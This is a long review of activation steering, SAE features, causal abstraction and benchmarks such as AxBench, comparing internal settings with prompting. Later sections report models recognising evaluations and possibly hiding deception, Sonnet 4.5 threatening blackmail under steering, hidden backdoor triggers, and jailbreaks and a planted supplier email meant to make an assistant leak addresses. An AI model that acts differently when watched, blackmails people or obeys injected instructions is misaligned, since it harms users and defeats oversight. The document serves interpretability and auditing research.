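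A difference-of-means vector, computed from prompts that showed more or less of the trait, did change the personality. None of the number-tracking features were among the 32 SAE features that contributed most to this vector. Eleven of those 32 distinguished anxious from calm language. A vector rebuilt from only the 32 features still steered the model, so a developer could start from a direction that works and then look up the labels of its features, instead of starting from labels.

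Part of this result has a simpler explanation. In a test of 90 answers, the neuroticism the model expressed did not correlate with the number in its prompt. If the model had not learned to act on the number, the features that tracked it had no behaviour to control. The result was also different for refusal, where 13 of the 32 features that contributed most to a vector for refusing were also good at detecting the prompts that call for it. Perhaps harmful requests lead to refusal fairly directly, while a number has to go through several steps before it can affect the model's tone.

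### Asking the model what its vector means

A direction's label can fail in the opposite way, describing the direction's effect correctly but not the texts that score high on it. Researchers computed an "evil" vector for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Anthropic's persona pipeline, then had the model define the vector.

1. They added the vector to the model and collected its answers to a set of questions.
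2. They added a new word to the vocabulary and froze everything else in the model.
3. They trained the new word's input vector until prompts containing the word produced answers like the steered ones.
4. They removed the steering and asked the model what the word meant.

The model described something like existential dread, with evil in a minor role. The same procedure turned "sycophancy" into warmth and "hallucination" into mysticism.

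To check the first definition, the researchers told the unsteered model to be dreadful but not evil. Its answers lay about as far along the "evil" vector as the steered answers did, but a judge model rated them 19 out of 100 for evil on average, compared with 93 for the steered answers. So "evil" describes the effect of adding the vector well, but a monitor that relied on the vector would wrongly flag text that is dreadful but not evil, such as gloomy poetry.

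The model's definition depends on the training answers, though. When the researchers trained the new word on the evil answers they had used to compute the vector, instead of on steered answers, the result seemed simply evil, so the dread might come partly from quirks that steering adds to the text. Such a definition is best used as a hypothesis to test, as they did with the "dreadful but not evil" prompt.

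### Separate directions for detection and intervention

One response is to use separate directions for detecting a concept and for intervening on it. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) start with an already specified concept and ask which information from the model gives the best direction for it, an approach they call targeted feature learning.

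For gender, they take sentences in which the next word could be "he" or "she". The familiar method records the activations with each word filled in and averages the difference. Another method uses gradients, which show how the model's loss on each word would change with the activation *h*:

*v* = average of (∂loss("he")/∂*h* − ∂loss("she")/∂*h*)

Moving along *v* makes "she" more likely and "he" less likely. The Jacobian lens uses the same kind of information for single words.

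An invented example shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose the activations for "she" and "he" differ by (3, 1) on average, but the later layers use only the second number, doubling it to get a score for preferring "she". The difference of means is (3, 1), which separates the two groups well because it includes the large difference in the first number. The gradient method gives (0, 2). A push of length 1 raises the score by about 0.6 along the difference of means and by 2 along the gradient.

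Drechsel and Herbold compared six such methods with ready-made SAE features on 15 tasks and ten models of up to 9 billion parameters. Every intervention had to keep general text prediction within 1 per cent of its original score. The difference of activation means was the best detector. Gradient-based methods were best for intervention, particularly one that changes weights instead of activations. Among methods that change activations, averaging gradients had about twice the effect of averaging activations, though most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used all layers instead of choosing one. SAE features had the smallest average effect.

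The comparison puts the activation methods at some disadvantage. Both versions of a sentence have identical activations until "he" or "she" appears, so these methods have to measure activations at that word, while an intervention must act before the model writes it. Choosing SAE features at the earlier position raised their average effect on the target word's probability from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the effect of the gradient methods. The tests also measured only the next word, so they don't show which method best steers a whole letter.

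The office assistant's developer could use one direction to detect that the model is about to write a home address and another to change what it writes. Conditional steering already works this way. She would then need to test the first direction only for detection and the second only for its effect on the output.

### A different catalogue every time

The features an SAE learns depend on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in these starting numbers. For one MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features had only 30 per cent of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

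Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing within about 45 degrees of it. Roughly half the features recurred in nearly every SAE, and a tenth in almost none. (These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ.) Much longer training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off.

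Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tend to respond to word fragments and punctuation. The unstable features are not pure noise, because they cover much the same region of activation space from run to run. Each SAE just divides that region differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the features recurred across runs, yet automatic descriptions of them could still predict well when they were active. A good score for a label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. A developer who finds a "home address" feature could train a second SAE and check whether the feature appears again. She could also build a dictionary from features that recur across several runs. In these tests, such a dictionary reconstructed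 activations almost as accurately as an ordinary SAE.

### When any explanation fits

The obvious way to test an unreliable label is to change the feature and check the result. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such experiments show. It compares a network with a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour.

In a sentence such as "Ann and Bob came in, and Bob gave the book to", the next word should be "Ann". One possible algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Researchers test whether a language model works this way by looking for the intermediate variable, the giver's position, in its activations.

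1. They run the model on two sentences, one in which the giver was named first and one in which the giver was named second.
2. They apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, which rewrites each activation as a new list of numbers. Part of the list is supposed to hold the variable.
3. They copy that part from one list into the other and reverse the map.
4. They let the model continue, and check whether it gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

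Researchers usually train the map to make step 4 succeed, then test it on new sentences. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test cannot fail if the map may be any reversible function, because a perfect match then exists between any algorithm and any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

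A sufficiently complex map can work like a lookup table. Since each input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and return an activation that produces that answer. Because the map does the computing, passing the test is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

This also happens in practice. For sentences like the one about Ann and Bob, the researchers trained complex maps on Pythia, a family of small open language models. The maps reached almost perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained.

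Researchers therefore have to restrict the map, and most allow only linear ones. This assumes that models store concepts linearly, and the result of the test depends on whether they do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the assumption. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence in a clearly non-linear form, but at the time nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

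Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn one from limited data. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps trained with one set of names worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names, so an ordinary held-out test is too weak. One could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but researchers had the same debate about probes and never agreed on how to balance the two.

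*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree under every intervention without revealing where the network represents each variable. So even a successful match leaves open where to intervene to control the network.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test much harder to pass by accident, but not hard enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can combine a direction that only distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes outputs.

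Suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the later layers ignore it. The model writes a plural verb when the second number is positive. A sentence about one man has the activation (−1, −1), so the verb is "is". Now suppose someone proposes (1, 2) as the direction for gender. Changing the gender from −1 to 1 along this direction means adding (1, 2) twice, which gives (1, 3), so the model writes "are". The model doesn't use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, but the experiment makes it seem to.

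The researchers found such a handle in a real Pythia model, using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found another for a reasonable-looking variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Changing this handle altered the tens digit as a carried 1 should. But when they removed the two dimensions containing it, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This suggests that the model does not normally add this way, though the test isn't conclusive because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

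Turning up a parasite feature has the effect its label describes, so someone who only wants to change the output might not mind using one. But turning it down may not stop the behavior. An engineer could find a "home address" feature that reliably makes the office assistant write addresses when turned up, remove it, and see the assistant still sending them.

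## Do internal settings work better than instructions?

A developer who can describe what she wants could simply tell the model. Companies train chat models to follow written instructions, but they usually don't train them with vectors added at a middle layer. An instruction can also include conditions and exceptions. For the office assistant, the developer might write: "Never put a customer's home address in anything you send outside the firm. Office addresses are fine. If you leave an address out, tell the employee."

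Those three sentences cover most of the specification. A steering vector pushes the model the same way whether it is writing to a colleague or a supplier, and restoring the exceptions requires detectors, which introduce their own errors. Employees can also read and correct the instruction, and it works on a rented model whose activations the firm can't see.

Many internal settings are made using instructions. Anthropic's persona vectors and Davarmanesh and colleagues' directions both come from the activations of a model told to display the concept. If the instruction already works, the vector may be only a rough copy of its effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) designs its steering to mimic the effect of a prompt.

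A model's design does not guarantee that adding a vector will work. Each layer adds to the residual stream, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that every later layer processes the changed stream non-linearly, so the final effect is not a simple function of the vector. The note concludes that researchers should judge these methods by their results, such as whether steering works better than prompting.

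### AxBench

In January 2025 a group at Stanford released AxBench, a benchmark that compares prompting, fine-tuning and internal steering on the same task. The model must follow an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while working a given concept into its answer. The concept can be a subject, such as "terms related to apple trees", or a rule, such as "include a telephone number in your response".

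The researchers used two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model from the automatic labels of SAE features. For each concept, they had 72 example answers that included it and 72 that didn't. For prompting, they had another language model write a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. For steering, they chose the strength using half of the test instructions and measured performance on the other half.

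A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own use of the benchmark. They turned up a feature for alcohol and asked Gemma how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score, a harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they turned up a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, Gemma described Beijing. This got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The harmonic mean approaches zero as any one rating does, so the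 benchmark scores this answer 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.

AxBench also tests detection, which is how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Chance is 0.5. The average results were:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
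| A vector trained by gradient descent | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations at the prompt's tokens, so it is a kind of internal setting, though more complicated than a single vector.

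Prompting's lead over LoReFT came entirely from the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. In Gemma-2-2B, both scored about 0.71. Prompting presumably did better in the larger model because that model follows instructions better.

The SAEs did badly even though every concept came from the label of one of their own features. Using labelled examples to choose features made the SAEs much better at detection but no better at steering, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that few features both respond to a concept and produce it. A bad label also hurts the SAE more than it hurts prompting, because the prompted model and the judge both use the same written label, even if it describes the feature badly.

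### Better-trained vectors

The vector trained by gradient descent scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, although both methods steer by adding a single direction at one layer. Hewitt (2026) argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this is a general pattern. He cites several earlier works, including his own *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, as evidence that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and harm text quality less. The two methods make the same kind of change (the form of the intervention) but find the direction by different procedures (the estimators). If a prompt beats a difference of means in a test, the result may therefore show only that the estimator was poor.

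This is compatible with Im and Li's proof in favour of the difference of means, because the proof concerns distances between activations, while AxBench scores the text the model generates.

Other work suggests that a single vector can have a large effect if its values are right. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that could apply information learned in fine-tuning to questions that did not mention it. Fine-tuning had often done little more than add one fixed vector. Vectors that the researchers trained directly did as well as LoRA or better, except on tasks involving a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Adila and Cooper (2025), in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, note that ReFT, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, can match LoRA while training 15 to 65 times fewer parameters.

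A case from November 2026 shows how much the data behind a direction matters. A widely read blog post had described how GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's maths by writing a program that edited its weights, with no training. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is equivalent to activation steering. If *W* is a weight matrix, *a* its input, *v* a direction and *s* another fixed vector, then

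(*W* + *vs*ᵀ)*a* = *Wa* + (*s* · *a*)*v*

so the edited matrix adds *v* with a strength that depends on the current activations. The small model often got stuck in loops, and Astra had computed *v* from short artificial texts with and without repetition. A direction computed from the model's own attempts at problems was substantially less effective, although the form of the edit was the same.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tried to close the gap with prompting by changing how the vector is trained. The trained methods in AxBench learn to make sample answers with the concept more probable. Chat models, however, also learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. The researchers' method, RePS, therefore trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the vector is added, the model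 should prefer the answer with the concept. When the direction is removed, it should prefer the other one. In each case the method computes

preference = weight × (average log-probability of the preferred answer) − (average log-probability of the other answer)

and minimises

loss = −log *σ*(preference with the vector added) − log *σ*(preference with the direction removed)

where *σ*(*p*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*p*)). The weight is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds the preferred answer much less likely than the other. Without such a correction, unusual concepts would be hard to train. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, is very improbable. The researchers suspect that an earlier method, BiPO, fails at drastic changes because it keeps the steered model close to the original one.

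To remove a direction *v* from an activation *h*, RePS computes

new *h* = *h* − (max(0, *h* · *v*) / |*v*|²) *v*

If *v* is (1, 0), this turns (3, 1) into (0, 1) but leaves (−3, 1) unchanged, because that activation contains none of the concept to remove. The method also varies the strength at random during training, which, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), is meant to improve steering and make it less variable.

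On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat both BiPO and the ordinary training objective, and it worked for LoRA and LoReFT as well as for single vectors. It needed only 72 pairs of answers per concept, whereas *COLD-Steer* says the better steering methods usually need hundreds to thousands of examples. Prompting still worked better than RePS, though RePS narrowed the gap.

### The case for SAEs, reopened

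Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut AxBench. They suspected that the automatic labels were the weak point, so they labelled features with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, including cooking, law and sports.

1. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active.
2. They treated the feature as a detector that predicts a tag, such as "baseball", whenever this share is above a threshold.
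3. They scored how well each feature predicted each tag, using a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is.
4. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores (Arad and colleagues' measure of whether a feature promotes its own words), and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B at strengths from 100 to 575 and used AxBench's ratings to choose the best strength for each. With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

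The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. LoRA might well have scored higher too if they had trained it on the tags.

This procedure also selects its features, searching about 131,000 of them for those that match some tag well, while AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a method can produce it. Part of the improvement came from the search alone, since the selected features steered better than random ones even when both sets kept their old automatic labels. A developer who needs a feature for customers' home addresses can't switch to a different concept just because it has a better feature.

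The change in how strengths are chosen probably matters less. AxBench already chose a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used the same strength for every feature. Their test does use more instructions to choose the strength, 20 for each feature.

The rebuttal does not overturn AxBench's measurement, since 100 random features with their automatic labels again scored about as low. But it changes the interpretation of that score, because the selected features came close to prompting when rated on the concept alone. Well-labelled features can therefore produce the concepts they are named after, and most of the remaining gap with prompting must come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think it more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

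They also found answers that the judge had plainly misjudged. One feature, labelled "training", made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave the drawing 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people rate some answers more generously than the judge, but gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another. A more serious limit is that Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, well using a different set of SAEs.

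*Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes by one of AxBench's creators to a joke song about the dispute, says that no internal method beats prompting on the basic version of the task. It adds that the original work on the Golden Gate Bridge feature never compared clamping with a simple prompt.

### Where a setting could still be worth having

AxBench tests whether a model can add a concept to its answer, which models can easily do when asked. Instructions may do worse on other tasks. For example, switching off experts shortened reasoning more than Wang, Fayyaz and Peng's prompt asking for brevity did. But they tried only one such prompt, and a better one might have shortened it more.

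One advantage of a vector is that a developer can adjust its strength numerically, for example from 1.0 to 1.1, whereas an instruction such as "be slightly more formal" does not specify an exact amount. AxBench does not test whether this gives developers finer control, because it uses only the best strength it can find for each concept. Panickssery and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting a vector moves a behaviour in opposite directions, but not that small changes in strength have small, predictable effects. Prompts can also call for different degrees of a behaviour, as in the series that Anthropic wrote to test its persona vectors.

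Supporters of steering also point out that a vector takes up no room in the prompt. A model stores numbers for every token in its context so that later tokens can attend to them, and a prompt adds to this store. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculated the extra memory for a typical model with 7 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens:

| Method | Extra memory, as a share of the context's |
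|---|---|
| Prompt of 100 tokens | about 2.5 per cent |
| One steering vector | about 0.02 per cent |
| LoRA or ReFT adapter of rank 8 | about 0.39 per cent |

The vector adds about a hundredth as much overhead as the prompt, but the prompt's overhead is already small and makes up a smaller share of the total in longer contexts. A 100-token prompt takes up 0.6 per cent of a 16,384-token context. Wu calculates that none of these methods adds much computation either. These figures are estimates from formulas, not measurements of a running system. In practice, the engineering needed to apply a vector could easily outweigh the savings. Developers can merge a LoRA adapter into the weights so that it adds no overhead at run time, but this is impractical if the model has to switch between many adapters.

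Settings differ far more in the time and money needed to find them than in the computing needed to run them. A prompt takes minutes to write, and a difference of means takes minutes to compute. *Methodological disaster zone* estimates that training Google's Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs behind AxBench's concepts, would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing, excluding the cost of running the models to collect their activations. Google released the collection for others to use for free, and training a single SAE would cost much less. But a company with a private model would have to train its own SAEs.

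The best evidence for internal settings concerns users who try to talk a model out of its instructions. A system prompt and a user's message are both text in the same context, and a clever message can override or weaken the prompt. A vector that outside software applies at every token is not part of that text, so a user's message can't change it. Wu and colleagues tested this by using RePS to suppress concepts while attackers tried to bring them back with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. The suppression held up against attacks that defeated instructions not to mention the concept. On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS also suppressed concepts better than vectors trained with the ordinary objective did.

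This matters for the office assistant, which reads email from strangers. A supplier's message might say "company policy now requires the customer's full address", and the assistant might act on it. A vector would still steer the assistant away from giving addresses, but it would also do so when an employee looks one up. The jailbreak tests also used AxBench's concepts, which are easier to separate than home addresses and office addresses. A hook on outgoing mail has the same advantage of operating outside the conversation, and it affects only outgoing mail.

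Steering could also be useful for auditing, because an instruction can change what an auditor wants to test. If she wants to know how a model behaves when it believes that its actions are real, writing "this is not a test" may make it more suspicious. Steering could weaken the model's recognition of tests without adding any text. Auditors increasingly need a way to do this. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research had trouble testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 because the model recognised many of the tests. By February 2026, Apollo could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had low rates of deception partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

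Removing the vectors for words such as "fake" sometimes led Sonnet 4.5 to threaten blackmail in Anthropic's test, though perhaps not because it had stopped recognising the test. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a vector optimised on one example brought out a test model's hidden misbehaviour, but a sentence implying that nobody was monitoring also did so, because the model had been designed to respond to it. A vector would be more useful for a model whose trigger nobody knows, but if that model behaved well under steering, an auditor could not easily tell whether it was safe or the steering had failed. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* advises against relying on steering partly for this reason, since Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, can already recover from being steered.

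## Are settings reliable across strengths, combinations and prompts?

A developer usually tests a setting at a few strengths on a sample of prompts, then applies the best strength to everything the model writes. This works only if the tests predict the setting's effect in untested cases. A slightly higher strength should give slightly more of the concept, two settings used together should give both effects, and a setting should have the same effect on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones.

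### A narrow range of strengths

A steering strength that works for one prompt can fail for another. In 2025 a researcher tried to rebuild Golden Gate Claude on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. One SAE feature at layer 15 of 32 clearly responded to the tower. When the researcher added that feature's direction at a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure. At 11, it answered with repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, however, the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11, while a strength of 8 had no obvious effect.

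A sweep over 50 prompts showed the same pattern. The model behaved as usual at low strengths and wrote things like "E E E E E" at high ones. The best results came from a small range in between, at about half the length of a typical activation in that layer, or twice the feature's highest value in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature in a larger model to ten times its highest value, but in Llama anything above about four times almost always produced gibberish. It is unclear why the larger model stayed coherent at a much higher strength.

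Even the best strength worked only some of the time. On 400 new instructions, rated as in AxBench, the steered model averaged 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The average combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a system prompt that told the model to mention the tower. An answer's combined score is either zero or at least 1, so at least 56 per cent of the steered answers must have scored zero on one or more of the three ratings.

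Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction produced more mentions of the tower without lowering the other ratings. AxBench had found the opposite on Gemma models, so advice about how to steer one model may not apply to another. Sampling less randomly and penalising repeated words also made the text more fluent.

Raising the strength can also backfire with methods that don't use SAE features, as it did with te Lintelo and colleagues' expert mask for a Microsoft model. One remedy is to let the strength depend on the current activation, as GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model did. Wang and colleagues improved that edit by training the vector that sets its strength.

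### One vector for four tasks

Making a steering vector longer can change which concept it steers for. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four tasks, only one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. This is a separate problem from a narrow range, where a longer vector can still mean more of the same concept until the model breaks down.

He trained the vectors by gradient descent to make good examples of each task probable, with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

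An invented example shows how a network could respond to one direction in this way. Let *x* be the amount of the direction in an activation, and suppose three units in a later layer together compute

ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 2) + ReLU(*x* − 3)

This is zero until *x* reaches 1, rises to 1 at *x* = 2, falls back to zero at *x* = 3 and stays there. A network with four such bands at different places could do four different things as *x* increases.

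In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated one. This too needs only simple parts. Suppose the first vector is (1, 0), the second is (0, 1), and the later layers compute three scores from an activation (*x*, *y*):

task 1 = ReLU(*x* − *y*)

task 2 = ReLU(*y* − *x*)

task 3 = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

The first vector alone gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives 0, 1 and 0. Their sum, (1, 1), gives 0, 0 and 1.

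The two experiments contradict both parts of the linear representation hypothesis as Olah stated it: that a concept's intensity is the length of its vector, and that concepts combine by adding their vectors. A developer who tests a vector at strengths of 1 and 2 therefore has no guarantee of how it will behave at 1.5, and two vectors that each passed their tests may have new effects when combined.

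The obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, whereas a difference of means or an SAE feature corresponds to something the model really uses. Someone who optimises a vector to do something strange will probably succeed, just as someone can craft an image that fools a classifier, but such an image doesn't show that the classifier gets ordinary photographs wrong.

He replies that he sees no reason to call the other vectors more natural. He notes that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, and that the mean of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

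A natural vector could be defined as one made up of the features for its concept. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers. When the vectors were broken down into SAE features, the feature that matched the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. By this definition, ordinary steering vectors are not natural either. But SAE labels are often wrong and the features differ from one training run to the next, so the problem could be with the SAE features and labels rather than the vectors.

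Given this objection, the experiments show only that strange behaviour is possible in common language models, not how often it happens with vectors that nobody designed to cause it. Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear, and argues only that nobody should rely on this. His warning applies most directly to vectors trained by gradient descent. In at least one case, nobody designed the strange behaviour. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that both adding and subtracting a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" reduced disclaimers.

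Combining several settings for the *same* concept is safer but may gain little. Llama 3.1 8B has many features for the Eiffel Tower, but using two or eight of them at once, with strengths chosen by an automatic search, worked only marginally better than using one. Perhaps the features were redundant, or the search missed the best combination.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition and gave early evidence that a vector can work on average and still fail on many prompts. The effect varied widely between inputs, and for some behaviours the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) report in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that many behaviours could not be steered at all, even when the researchers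 tried every layer and a range of strengths.

Results also vary widely between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on 36 models from 14 families, while most earlier studies had reported results for only a few models. Some of the 36 did not improve, and some got worse.

To find out why steering fails for some behaviours, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, returned to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For each question, they measured

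effect = (score of the desired answer − score of the other answer) with steering − the same difference without steering

The average effect was positive, but steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. Depending on the behaviour, this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

They found two measurements that predict which behaviours will be unreliable to steer, and a developer can make both before steering anything. One is directional agreement, the cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. Suppose three pairs give (3, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average is about (2.3, 0), and the cosines are 1, 0.89 and 0.89. If the pairs instead give (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are 1, −0.45 and 0.45. Both steering vectors point the same way, but the second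 describes only one of its three pairs well and points away from another.

The other measurement is separation. The researchers projected the activations onto the line between the two group means and computed

*d*′ = distance between the means / typical spread within a group

Suppose messages with home addresses average 5 on this line and messages with office addresses average 0. If the spread within each group is 1, *d*′ is 5 and the groups barely overlap. With a spread of 5, *d*′ falls to 1, and many messages are closer to the other group's average than to their own. Behaviours with high agreement and high separation had larger effects and fewer reversals.

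Good separation does not guarantee control, though. Galeone and colleagues could tell real things from invented ones perfectly but could not produce refusals with the mean difference. So a low *d*′ is a good reason not to use a vector, but a vector with a high *d*′ still needs testing. The two measurements were made on one model with multiple-choice questions, and may work less well for letters or tool calls.

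Collecting more examples makes the vector more stable but does not necessarily make its effects more reliable. Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely from sample to sample when made from 5 to 30 examples, but were nearly identical, with cosines above 0.99, when made from 200 to 500. Even these vectors moved the model's answers the wrong way on a third of the questions. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts, and the resulting vectors had cosines with one another from 0.07 to 0.86. No format clearly steered better than the rest, and the success of steering depended much more on the behaviour than on how the prompts were worded.

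In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2025) attributes the unreliability to the simplicity of the method. If a model represents a behaviour in a curved or scattered way, no single steering vector can fit it. This is plausible, but the differences could also agree poorly because of which examples were chosen or where the measurements were taken. Davarmanesh and colleagues, for example, could steer towards far more fears once they recorded a different formatting token. A developer would have to rule out such causes before concluding that a behaviour is not linear.

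In the 2024 work, vectors that worked on the kind of prompt they came from tended to work on other kinds too, so a small set of varied tests can reveal a lot. The best one-example vectors in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* also worked on new prompts. However, average performance on typical prompts matters less when someone is trying to get round the setting. If a vector fails on 3 per cent of phrasings, an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one gets through.

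### A formal test of control

Most of these studies test whether an average moves in the right direction. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a setting must bring the output to a stated value, leave other outputs alone and use only a limited push. The paper defines each requirement in numbers so that a developer can check it.

The specification starts with a readout, which is one or more numbers computed from the model's output to represent the behaviour. For the office assistant, the readout might be the score of the customer's house number minus the score of the word "omitted" at the point where the model could write either. A target set pairs prompts with the readouts the developer wants. A preservation set contains other prompts on which the model's predictions should not change. For the assistant, these could be letters with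 office addresses.

A setting adds a direction, multiplied by a strength, at each of a few sites, such as the output of one attention head at one token. Its energy is the squared length of each added vector, summed over the sites and averaged over all prompts.

Let *q* be the list of changes in the readout that the target prompts need, and *F* the list of changes that the setting actually causes. The setting earns a certificate if it meets three conditions:

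|*q* − *F*| / |*q*| ≤ *ε*

average change on the preservation set ≤ *δ*

energy ≤ *κ*

The reference limits are 0.4, 0.001 and 2. A tiny constant in the first condition prevents division by zero. Suppose two prompts need their readouts to rise by 3 and 4, so that |*q*| is 5. If they rise by 3 and 2 instead, the remaining error is (0, 2), which has length 2. Dividing this by |*q*| gives 2/5 = 0.4, which just meets the first condition. The change on the preservation set is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the setting. Among settings that meet all three conditions, the best one uses few sites and little energy.

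Trying every combination of sites would take far too long, so the method looks for a good one in four steps.

1. For each possible site and direction, it uses gradients to estimate how a small push would change the readout on every target prompt.
2. It picks a few candidates whose estimated effects add up to the required change. One version, Driver-OMP, keeps adding the candidate that best accounts for whatever is still missing. Another, Coverage-Driver, prefers candidates that help many prompts, and stops giving credit for a prompt once its change is covered.
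3. It fits the strengths of the chosen candidates together.
4. It runs the real model with the setting, because the estimates are accurate only for small pushes.

Zhang then proposes six tests of the result.

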